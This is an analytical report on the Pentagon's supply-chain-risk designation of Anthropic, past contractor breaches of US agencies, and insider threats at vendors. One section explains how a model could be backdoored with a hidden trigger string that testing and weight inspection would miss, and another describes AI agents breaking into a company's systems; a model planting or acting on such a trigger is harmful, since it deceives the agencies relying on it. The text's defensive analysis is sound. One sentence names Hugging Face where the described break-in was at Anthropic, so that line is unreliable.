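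At the May hearing, the judges in the majority had also worried about how little anyone knows about these models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying the model "is still unpredictable" and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are fair, but they apply equally to the models that replaced Claude.

Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition, every one of them manipulates a product to deny a function. If that definition covers them all, the only real limit on an agency head is the requirement to consider less intrusive measures. The majority gave the Pentagon wide latitude on that requirement too. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's use of Claude. That is a sensible reason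 for not studying hundreds of contracts, but it doesn't quite explain why the department couldn't simply have written a clause telling its contractors to stop using Claude in its systems.

Anthropic also lost its procedural challenge. The department had skipped the advance notice that § 4713 normally requires, saying the matter was urgent. The judges held that any mistake was harmless because the department sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic answered them, and Hegseth refused on June 3 to reconsider.

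### Where the courts disagree

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. Both courts can be right about the definitions, because Anthropic could be a "person" who "manipulates" a system without being an "adversary" who might "subvert" one.

They do disagree about motive. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the department gave it a large contract anyway. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when he refused the contract term. Katsas concluded that the refusal, not the speech, caused the exclusion.

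Lin gave more weight to what officials said at the time, including Hegseth's complaints about "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and to how poorly the security explanation held up.

The timeline is good evidence that the refusal prompted the government's actions, but the refusal doesn't explain their extent as well. A department that needs an unrestricted model has a reason to stop using a restricted one, but no obvious reason to stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain that ban because it reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain. Lin considered the whole campaign, which may account for some of the difference between the two rulings.

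### The dissent

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, found no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Henderson's dissent relies on a common rule of interpretation, under which a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. For example, a sign banning "knives, guns and other items" from a courtroom would not cover handkerchiefs. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson read it as covering only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On that reading, the phrase does not cover openly enforcing a contract.

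She also considered the vendor that replaces Anthropic, which will know that refusing the Pentagon's terms could get it labeled a national security threat. In practice, the majority's reading would turn a law about tampering into a bargaining tool for the Pentagon.

In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own discussions of the law suggest a narrower purpose.

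The text gives the majority some support, however. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the verbs. It had also used "adversary" in the 2010 statute but chose "any person" eight years later, so it had a suitable word available if it wanted to reach only enemies. On the other hand, foreign spies often work through companies that look harmless, and Congress might have chosen "any person" to cover them. Henderson's reading seems to fit Congress's concerns better, but the majority's is at least a possible reading of the text.

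### Appeals since September

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

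The California case is proceeding separately. In April, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, docketed an appeal of Lin's March order, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. Either case could reach the Supreme Court.

In the meantime, the § 4713 exclusion remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of what contractors build for them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including its sales to civilian agencies.

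### How much testing can rule out

By the end, the government's case rested on the possibility that the department's testers would miss something harmful in a future version of Claude. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon's record did not include an explanation of why its testing would be inadequate. The question of whether testing would catch such a problem still deserves an answer, because it applies to every vendor.

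Testing works well for common behavior. If a new model refuses one in every thousand requests of a certain kind, testers who try 100,000 such requests should see about a hundred refusals. But if the model misbehaves on only one request in a million, the same number of tests has roughly a 10% chance of revealing it even once.

Deliberate sabotage would be even harder to find, because the saboteur could choose the trigger. A model might behave perfectly until its input contained a particular string of characters that nobody else would think to type. Random testing would almost never find the trigger, and examining the model's weights would not reliably reveal it either.

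Testing therefore addresses the D.C. Circuit's concern better than the government's later one. Trained-in refusals are fairly open and frequent, so the department can find many of them by trying the model on the department's work. It can then reject the new version, ask for changes and keep the old one running in the meantime. It will miss some refusals because people in a real crisis will make requests that no tester imagined, which is a real drawback of using any model with safety training.

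Testing cannot rule out a deliberately poisoned model, so a customer has to rely partly on the vendor's honesty and on the security of its buildings and staff. The government was right that trust matters, but its evidence for distrusting Anthropic in particular was thin, since the company had stated its objections openly and offered to help with its own replacement. A foreign spy or an angry employee could also plant a secret trigger in a model at any AI company, including one whose chief executive agrees with the Pentagon.

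To reduce the damage if a vendor changes or switches off its model, an agency can run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks and investigate where their answers differ. It can also keep the tested version in reserve and limit what any model may do without a person's approval. These precautions protect against both careless and hostile vendors, and the agency can take them without deciding whom to trust or labeling anyone a threat to national security.

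## What break-ins through contractors show about vendor access

In four of the best-documented break-ins to US government systems, hackers linked to China or Russia took over access that a supplier held for ordinary reasons, such as checking job applicants' backgrounds or fixing officials' computers. These suppliers meant no harm, whereas the Pentagon worried about what Anthropic might do on purpose.

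The four suppliers held different kinds of access: a login, a software update, a signing key and a remote support tool. Narrower access would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others, though people who want vendors to have as little access as possible often cite cases like these.

### KeyPoint's login

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources department. It oversees more than two million background checks and security clearance investigations a year, and relied on a contractor, KeyPoint Government Solutions, for most of the fieldwork. According to the 2019 appeals court opinion in *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation*, KeyPoint's investigators could see the information in OPM's central database and send data in and out through an electronic portal, access they needed to do their jobs.

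On May 7, 2014, an intruder logged in to OPM's network with KeyPoint credentials, installed malware and created a back door. OPM was already watching a different hacker, whom it expelled on May 27 in an operation it called the "Big Bang", without knowing about the intruder who had used the KeyPoint credentials.

According to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016), the second intruder reached the servers that supported background investigations, and probably OPM's mainframe, in June. The intruder stole the investigation files in July and August, personnel records in December, and fingerprints in March 2015. OPM discovered the intrusion in April, 11 months after the first login, when a contractor on its security team noticed suspicious traffic.

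The intruder took files on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. The files could include a person's debts, drug use and visits to a therapist. The news site Krebs on Security (2016) noted that the theft also endangered spies. The CIA did its own background checks, so a supposed diplomat with no file at OPM was likely to be a CIA officer. The CIA reportedly withdrew several officers from Beijing.

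Krebs also reported that someone in the intelligence community had asked whether the intruders, who could copy files unseen for months, could also have changed some, for example to grant a security clearance to one of their own recruits. Krebs had heard no good answer. At a benefits office, intruders could similarly add invented households to the payment list, which might be harder to notice than a theft.

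Two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password, would have been the most useful control. Federal rules had long required it, but 99 percent of people needed only a password to get into OPM's networks, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Congressional investigators concluded that OPM could have significantly delayed or limited the breach by enforcing the rule when it first learned that hackers were after its investigation files.

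The intruder used the login of KeyPoint, a contractor, to get into OPM's network, then obtained more powerful credentials and moved around. Narrower permissions for KeyPoint would therefore have helped less on their own. OPM also needed internal barriers to keep someone who got into one part of the network from easily reaching the rest.

Politicians disagreed about whom to blame. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority's staff, called the breach preventable and said that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated warnings from their inspector general. The committee's Democrats put some of the blame on contractors. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, KeyPoint had stored OPM credentials improperly. Braun (2014), in *Files of more than 40,000 federal workers breached*, reported that a breach of KeyPoint itself may have exposed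 the files of more than 40,000 federal workers.

A stolen password is enough to get in only if the agency requires nothing else, so the contractor and the agency can both be at fault for a break-in. Victims of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) breach sued both the agency and its contractor KeyPoint. They alleged that 11 of the 21 OPM systems due for a new security authorization in 2014 had not received one, and that OPM kept running them after its inspector general advised shutting them down. The appeals court let the claims proceed. It held that KeyPoint could not share the government's immunity from lawsuits because the company had not shown that the government directed its alleged security failures.

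### SolarWinds' update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that monitors the computers on a network. Many federal agencies used it. Orion needs visibility into much of the network and, like most software, receives regular updates from its maker.

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds and used the company's software updates to get into its customers' networks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the method in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021).

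1. The hackers did a dry run, adding harmless test code to Orion to see whether anyone would notice.
2. From February 2020, they hid a back door in a file that SolarWinds later included in its updates.
3. SolarWinds unknowingly sent the updates to nearly 18,000 customers.
4. The hackers picked out a much smaller group of valuable targets, including federal agencies, and used the back door to enter their networks.

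The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and traced it to Orion. By then the back door had existed for about nine months. The hackers had been inside SolarWinds for longer, perhaps since January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022).

The SolarWinds hackers broke into nine government departments and stole thousands of officials' emails. Once inside, they used the privileged position of SolarWinds' Orion software to interfere with the systems that check users' identities, which let them into email stored in Microsoft's cloud. Newshub's *SolarWinds hackers could have been halted by simple security measure* (2021) put the cleanup costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

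Checking who sent the update would not have protected agencies, because it really did come from SolarWinds. A firewall would have been a much simpler and effective defense, because the back door had to contact the hackers' server for instructions and Orion had no need to contact unknown servers. CISA (2021), the agency that helps civilian departments defend their networks, told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections "would have neutralized the malware".

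CISA had seen cases where victims received the malicious update but had firewalls set up this way, and the hackers got no further. This is probably the best evidence in any of the four cases that restricting a supplier's software reduces the harm, since these organizations had the same bad update as everyone else. The comparison isn't perfect, because an organization with a strict firewall probably does other things well too. CISA also warned that the measure doesn't stop every kind of intrusion and that some agencies can't block all outgoing traffic.

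Detecting the break-in would have been much harder than preventing it. CISA's early-warning system looked for known threats at the edge of agencies' networks, and nobody yet knew about this one. CISA also said it had no figures on how many agencies divided their internal networks into zones, although it had long advised them to do so.

### Microsoft's signing key

When an official signs in to a cloud email service, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small file that proves who the official is. The system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail server opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. Anyone who steals the key can forge tokens for other people and open their mailboxes without their passwords or a second factor.

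The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official investigation by a panel of government and industry experts, describes how a hacking group linked to China used a Microsoft key to break into email accounts in May 2023. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and more than 500 related personal accounts. The victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

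Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced the keys for its consumer services by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government and business mailboxes too. With the key and the flaw, the hackers could access essentially any mailbox on Microsoft's cloud email service.

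The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through an alert it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that looked for unusual mailbox access. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. The Commerce Department had no such license, so it couldn't look back through its records. Microsoft first told Commerce that the theft there took place on June 21, but logs later showed access from June 6.

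Microsoft considered 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, including theft by an insider, which it thinks unlikely. When the board finished its work in March 2024, the company still didn't know. In September 2023, Microsoft had said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a file saved after a system crash. It told the board in November that this was inaccurate but didn't correct it publicly until the following March. Customers depend on a cloud company for the facts about its failures, and here they waited six months for a correction.

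The State Department could detect the intrusion but could not have prevented it, because no setting in its own accounts would have made the forged tokens invalid. Only Microsoft could have retired the key on time or fixed the flaw, and the board found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. An automated check of the kind FedRAMP 20x now encourages could have flagged every signing key past its retirement date. But the check would have had to cover the consumer system, which a reviewer focused on government mail might well have left out.

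The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". It also recommended that FedRAMP conduct special reviews of authorized services after very serious incidents. Nine months later, FedRAMP approved Microsoft's GCC High despite its reviewers' doubts.

### BeyondTrust's support tool

BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged access, lost control of a key. The Treasury Department used the company's cloud-based tool to let technicians control employees' computers remotely and fix problems.

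The Treasury Department (2024) told senators that intruders had obtained a key BeyondTrust used to secure this service. They used the key to override the service's security, enter workstations and open unclassified documents. The department attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. GBHackers' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* reports that the intruders had first exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's application to reach BeyondTrust's cloud account, where they found what they needed to get the key.

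SC Media's *Cyberattack hits BeyondTrust Remote Support SaaS implementations* dates the first detection to December 2, 2024, while GBHackers gives December 5. BeyondTrust notified the Treasury on December 8. The Treasury's notice doesn't give the date the intrusion began, so its total length is unclear.

*Chinese Hackers Accessed Yellen's Computer in Treasury Breach* (CPA Practice Advisor, 2025) reports that the intruders reached more than 3,000 files and more than 400 computers, including Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's. They seemed interested in sanctions and international affairs. They did not get into the department's email or classified systems, so the damage was bad but much smaller than at OPM.

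Just-in-time access suits a support tool because a technician needs an employee's computer for perhaps 20 minutes, then not again for months. But if BeyondTrust's own service controls when a session may open, someone with the company's key can probably open one at any time. The Treasury would have needed to control access itself, for example with a program on each computer that accepts a connection only after the employee asks for help. France's SecNumCloud rules go further and call for a second person to watch the session and block suspicious commands.

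GBHackers also reports that the attack did not affect BeyondTrust's FedRAMP versions. If that is right, the Treasury was using a version outside the program. This is slight evidence that the FedRAMP versions were safer, but one case can't rule out that the intruders just didn't find a way to them.

### How the four compare

| Access the supplier held | Time before discovery | Known losses | Control that would have helped most | Closest equivalent at an AI vendor |
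| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A login (KeyPoint) | 11 months | Files on 21.5 million people, 5.6 million sets of fingerprints | Two-factor authentication, then barriers inside the network | The agent's credentials, or an engineer's account |
| A software update (SolarWinds) | About nine months | Thousands of emails from nine departments | Blocking outgoing connections | A new version of the model or the software around it |
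| A signing key (Microsoft) | About a month | About 60,000 State Department emails, and mail from 21 other organizations | Retiring the key on time, which only Microsoft could do | The keys behind sign-ins to the vendor's cloud |
| A remote support tool (BeyondTrust) | Start date not given | More than 3,000 files from over 400 computers | Opening sessions only from the customer's side | An agent that operates an employee's computer |

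The size of the loss did not depend on how much access the supplier was supposed to have. An intruder using one of KeyPoint's ordinary user accounts took more than anyone else in the table. That intruder had a long time and met few obstacles. The hackers with Microsoft's key could have taken far more than they did, and Microsoft believes they held back, partly to avoid detection.

The periods are also hard to compare, because they depend as much on the victim as on the type of access. The State Department detected the stolen key in a month because it had paid for a log and employed people who knew how to use it. The board heard that few organizations analyzed that log in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to. A benefits office with two security staff could have gone much longer without noticing.

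### The same access at AI companies

An AI vendor may hold all four kinds of access, depending on where its model runs. On an isolated classified network, it usually holds only one, the ability to supply new versions. An attacker who broke into Anthropic could still try to tamper with the next Claude Gov model, as the Russian hackers did with Orion. The network's isolation would at least block a hidden program from contacting the attacker, the same protection that worked against the SolarWinds attack.

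That protection is much weaker when the vendor hosts the model. The benefits office has to send claims files to the vendor's servers, so it can't block the connection. It can allow traffic only to the vendor's address, but an intruder already inside the vendor's systems can read the files there.

The vendor's cloud also needs signing keys. An office can guard against stolen passwords by checking its caseworkers' identities itself through single sign-on, but the vendor's service usually then issues its own token to keep the caseworker signed in. Someone who could forge those tokens might read the prompts and saved files of every agency that uses the service. As in the Microsoft case, an agency could do little to prevent this except limit what it sends.

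The agent's credentials are the equivalent of KeyPoint's login, but they are harder to protect. A program can't confirm a login on a phone, so the office has to rely on other measures, such as credentials that expire within minutes and work only from one machine. Misuse is also harder to spot, because opening 100,000 files in a weekend should look strange for a KeyPoint investigator but may be normal for an agent that checks claims against tax records.

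Few AI vendors need a traditional remote support tool, but some of their agents operate a person's screen and keyboard. If the vendor's cloud controls such an agent, the vendor has much the same access to that computer as BeyondTrust had to the Treasury's computers. The office could reduce the risk by giving the agent a separate computer with nothing else on it.

### The Cathedral break-in at Anthropic

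Few intrusions into AI companies are publicly known. In the most relevant recent case, Cathedral, a security startup, broke into Anthropic in October 2026. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) gives both companies' accounts.

Cathedral said its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

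Both companies have an interest in their own version of events. A security startup gains attention from a dramatic break-in at a famous company, and an AI company needs its customers to believe their data are safe. But they agree that outsiders got in through another company's software. They disagree mostly about how serious the break-in was and whether Cathedral behaved properly.

For a government customer, Anthropic's list of what the agents did not reach is mildly reassuring. Keeping a company's payroll and messages apart from its models is a kind of separation, since an intruder in one would still have to break into the other. But researchers have reasons to stop early that a foreign intelligence service doesn't. At OPM, the first hacker took only manuals and other technical documents, which congressional investigators later described as a road map to the agency's systems. Internal messages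 can serve the same purpose, and an attacker could use a list of customer contacts to choose which official at the benefits office to send a convincing fake email.

An agency that vets its AI vendor carefully can still be exposed through a firm it has never heard of. In Anthropic's case, the weak point was its supplier's software. The BeyondTrust break-in also began with another company's application. In 2021, the group that later used the stolen key entered Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's computer. Microsoft had acquired the engineer's company the year before, and had connected the computer to its network without noticing that hackers had already compromised it.

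AI models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face themselves. The SolarWinds operation, by contrast, took a national intelligence service more than a year. If agents can now find a way into a leading AI company's business systems in half a day, suppliers will probably face many more attempts, including from people with much less skill and money.

### How far the cases can be generalized

These four cases don't show how likely an AI vendor is to cause a government breach. The suppliers are famous because something went wrong, and agencies work with a great many others. Nobody has published a failure rate per contract, and any estimate depends heavily on how many supplier connections agencies have. If they had 500 connections of this kind over ten years, four serious break-ins would mean a yearly risk of 1 in 1,250 for each connection. With 10,000 connections, the risk would be 1 in 25,000.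 An agency might reasonably spend far more money to avoid the first risk than the second.

The number of break-ins is also uncertain. Someone noticed each of these four, sometimes through luck or an expensive log, and others may have gone undetected. Judging the danger from known cases alone would overstate it by leaving out suppliers that had no trouble, but would also understate it because undetected break-ins are missing.

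Agencies also suffer break-ins on systems they run themselves. In July 2025, groups linked to China exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran on their own premises. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025) reports more than 400 victims, including the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. In 2021, hackers attacked Microsoft's email software in the same way, including versions that agencies hosted themselves. Microsoft wrote the flawed code in both cases, but the attacks did not depend on the company having a login, key or support tool, so removing its access would not have prevented them.

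This weakens the simplest argument for keeping vendors out. An agency that moves an AI model onto its own servers no longer has to worry about the vendor's signing keys, but it has to install security fixes, watch the logs and manage the accounts itself. Some agencies would do this badly. GAO found in late 2021 that agencies had not yet carried out about 900 of the roughly 3,700 cybersecurity recommendations it had made since 2010.

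The cases are more useful for judging how far an intruder can get after a supplier fails than how often suppliers fail. At OPM, intruders used one contractor's password to reach the whole archive because few controls blocked them. During the SolarWinds attack, a firewall rule kept the same malicious update from doing further harm. Those two cases are good evidence for limiting what a vendor's account or software can reach. The Treasury case is some evidence too, since the intruders did not get from the support tool to email or classified files.

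The Microsoft case supports a different precaution, which is to give the vendor less data. No agency could have restricted what that key could open, so agencies could have reduced their losses only by keeping less in the mailboxes. For the benefits office, this would mean sending the model the rent receipt and the income figure it needs to compare, without the family's name, address and bank details.

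## Whether vendor employees can be kept from misusing access

Vendor engineers are given the kind of login or key that the hackers who broke into OPM and the Treasury had to steal. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses it, intentionally or through carelessness.

Governments and vendors have many controls against insiders, most of them older than modern AI. Controls that seemed reasonable have failed at the National Security Agency (NSA), the software contractor Opexus, and Microsoft. Edward Snowden took a huge number of documents from the NSA. A fired Opexus employee deleted 96 government databases in an hour. Microsoft had engineers in China working on Pentagon systems for about a decade before the Pentagon's leaders noticed.

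### The controls in the order an engineer meets them

Before an AI vendor's engineer can support a model on a classified defense network, the company needs a facility clearance, the government's decision to trust a business with classified information. Officials examine who owns the company and whether foreigners could control it, and they investigate its senior managers. The process can be slow. For example, the Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic.

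The engineer then needs a personnel clearance. Investigators check the engineer's criminal record, debts and foreign contacts, and a government official decides whether to grant it. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

A federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, requires every company with a facility clearance to run an insider-threat program. The company must put a senior official in charge and train cleared employees to recognize warning signs, before they get access and every year afterward. It must also monitor what people do on its classified systems and report worrying information to the government.

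Monitoring produces many false alarms for each real one because few employees misuse their access. If one of 5,000 employees is stealing documents and the software wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, the security team gets about 50 innocent suspects and, at best, the one thief.

When something breaks, the vendor's engineer has to ask for access to one system, for a stated reason and a limited time, and the customer may have to approve the request. Microsoft sells a feature called Customer Lockbox that works this way, and a request lapses if the customer doesn't answer. Microsoft makes exceptions for emergencies and legal demands, so the feature would not protect a French ministry from an American warrant.

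A second engineer should have to approve the most dangerous actions, such as deleting a database. The system should record the whole session and keep the recording where neither engineer can erase it. When an engineer leaves, the company has to close all of their accounts, cut any open connections and take back their laptop.

An engineer supporting the benefits office would be subject to fewer of these controls. The office holds no classified information, so neither the clearances nor Part 117 would apply. It would depend on the vendor's background check, any screening required by the contract, and the technical limits on each repair.

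### Snowden at the NSA

Snowden had a Top Secret clearance and worked at an NSA site in Hawaii, first through Dell and then, from the spring of 2013, through the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. In June 2013, journalists began publishing documents he had given them. In a 2016 review, the House Intelligence Committee estimated that he had removed about 1.5 million documents and said his mass downloading began in July 2012. Snowden and some of the journalists dispute much of that review. If its dates are right, he began the copying months before he joined Booz Allen.

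The officials who cleared him were judging his past and could not predict that he would come to see the NSA's work as wrong. His last background check may also have been poor. USIS, a private company, did it in 2011, and the Justice Department later accused USIS of skipping the final quality review on at least 665,000 investigations.

Snowden's work as a systems administrator at the NSA let him move through files without looking suspicious. Reuters reported that the agency had not installed its newest anti-leak software in Hawaii because the site lacked the network capacity. According to an NSA memo to Congress, a civilian employee typed a password into Snowden's computer and Snowden captured it. He has denied stealing passwords.

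The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, promised to impose a two-person rule on systems administrators and to cut their number by about 90%. Three years later, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not fully carried out the two-person controls. The agency also couldn't prove how far it had reduced the number of privileged users, because it had no reliable count of how many it started with. In August 2016, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor at the NSA, who had been taking classified material home for about 20 years.

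Many people regard Snowden as a whistleblower, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the phone records program he exposed was illegal. Access controls restrict whistleblowers and spies alike, so an agency or AI company that tightens them should also give employees a safe way to report wrongdoing.

### The deleted databases at Opexus

Opexus provides software for handling public records requests, audits and other work to more than 45 federal agencies, and hosts data for some of them. Two of its employees, twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, had gone to prison after pleading guilty in 2015 to crimes that included conspiring to get into a government computer.

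When Opexus discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired both brothers in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed.

- **4:50 p.m.** Opexus disabled Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection, but Muneeb's access still worked.
- **4:55 p.m.** Sohaib tried to log in and failed. Muneeb got in and told him so.
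- **4:56 p.m.** Muneeb locked other users out of one agency's database and gave the command to delete it.
- **4:58 p.m.** He deleted a Department of Homeland Security database.
- **4:59 p.m.** He asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.
- **5:52 p.m.** By this time he had deleted about 96 databases.

He then copied about 1,805 files belonging to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) from his company laptop to a USB drive. Two days later he tried at least three times to get into a laptop owned by Homeland Security. A vendor may be unable to shut off an agency's equipment, so it has to tell the agency about a dismissal immediately.

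Opexus had a procedure for removing access, but it worked for only one twin. Internal reports described in Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) blamed a "major lapse" in security. NIST's catalog lets each organization set its own deadline for disabling a departing employee's access. Even a one-hour deadline can be too long, since Muneeb needed only about an hour. The employer has to close the accounts before it tells the employee about the dismissal, or at the same moment.

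Requiring a second person to approve deletions would probably have prevented most of the damage, even with Muneeb's account still open. Without that requirement, one account could delete dozens of live agency databases in a row. Companies rarely need to delete an agency's live database, so asking a colleague to confirm each deletion would add almost no work.

The US Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* describes an earlier offense that prompt removal of access would not have prevented. On February 1, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the EEOC. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and someone later used it to open that person's email. No repair required that password, so limiting his access to what each task needed might have stopped him. Storing passwords in a form that no employee could read would have been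 better still.

In CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company says that it checked seven years of each brother's history, in line with government and industry standards. Muneeb started in October 2023, so his check missed the 2015 convictions by about a year, though a search engine would have found them. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, but if it counts from the date of conviction, a check run in December 2026 would also miss them.

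Opexus also retrained its human resources staff, and the people who hired the twins have left. It has been less specific about technical limits. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*, Senator Bill Cassidy asked what had been in place to limit deletions. He also noted that Opexus had FedRAMP certification, which requires a staff screening policy. Opexus had such a policy but still hired the twins, who had already conspired to hack the State Department.

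Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. Sohaib signed a plea agreement the same day but backed out during the hearing. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) let prosecutors use his signed statement of facts anyway. On May 7, a jury convicted him of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegal gun possession. The US Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026.

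Opexus says it helped agencies restore their data, but The Record cites a Bloomberg report that certain agencies permanently lost every public records request from February 14 to 18. According to Ars Technica's *Fired hacker twins forget to end Teams recording, capture own crimes* (2026), the twins also accidentally recorded themselves in Microsoft Teams, which provided good evidence but did not protect the databases.

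### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft wanted to use its engineers in China and other countries to maintain the department's cloud systems, so it hired Americans with security clearances to supervise them. The engineers gave instructions remotely to these Americans, called digital escorts, who had the access to the systems.

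This looks like separation of duties, since neither person could do the job alone. It also resembles SecNumCloud's supervised repairs, which depend on the supervisor understanding the commands. Burke (2025), in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, reported that escorts often lacked the skill to judge the work. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience, paid barely more than the minimum wage. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one said. An engineer who helped develop the system said that an escort would not have known if a script named as a server fix was actually harmful.

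Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement and the government had approved it. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel". It didn't mention that those personnel could be foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts could come from a staffing company. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessor it paid, but not directly to federal officials. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan.

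John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor". The department would have done better to ask who types the commands, from which country, and which of the people involved understand them.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the July 2025 report, and Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the department's cloud contracts, according to KSL's *Microsoft to stop using engineers in China for tech support*. ProPublica reported that in September the department limited work on its cloud systems to "personnel from non-adversarial countries", which ruled out staff based in China. The department also required escorts to be "technically qualified" in the system they give access to, and vendors to log the participants in each session, their countries, and every command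 they ran.

In December 2025, Congress wrote the ban into law, naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department had also opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit. When ProPublica asked about the progress of both that December, the department did not answer. Nobody has publicly shown that an engineer in China did any harm, but the escorts couldn't follow the work, so harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

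The rules on qualified escorts and logs seem more valuable than the ban. The ban removes a real danger, because China's government has broad legal power to demand help from people there, but it would not have stopped Snowden or the Akhters, who all worked in the United States. It also covers only the Pentagon. ProPublica found that Microsoft had also used escorts in its cloud for civilian agencies, which the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers used for their investigations.

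### What is different at an AI company

An engineer who repairs a cloud service usually works on a system that customers are already using, and a customer can ask to approve the session. The people with the most power at an AI company do their work earlier, when they train the model, so a customer such as a benefits office has no session to approve. Whatever these employees change reaches every customer who takes the new version.

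Few employees can make such a change, and a company can watch 40 people much more closely than 4,000. But two-person approval is weaker in a small team whose members know and trust each other, because they may approve each other's changes after a glance, particularly in the week before a release.

The clearance system also does little here because its main purpose is to keep secrets from leaking. An engineer who trains a model on public text doesn't handle classified files and so needs no clearance, even if the model is later used on a classified network. Part 117 requires monitoring on classified systems, which do not normally include the computers used to train a commercial model. Anthropic's facility clearance therefore gave the Pentagon only limited assurance about the people who shape Claude.

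A small change by one person can have a wide effect. In May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, altered the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok without permission. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the person had got around its review process, and promised to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. Users noticed quickly because the answers were so odd, but few people would notice if an insider made a model slightly more willing to approve a certain kind of housing claim.

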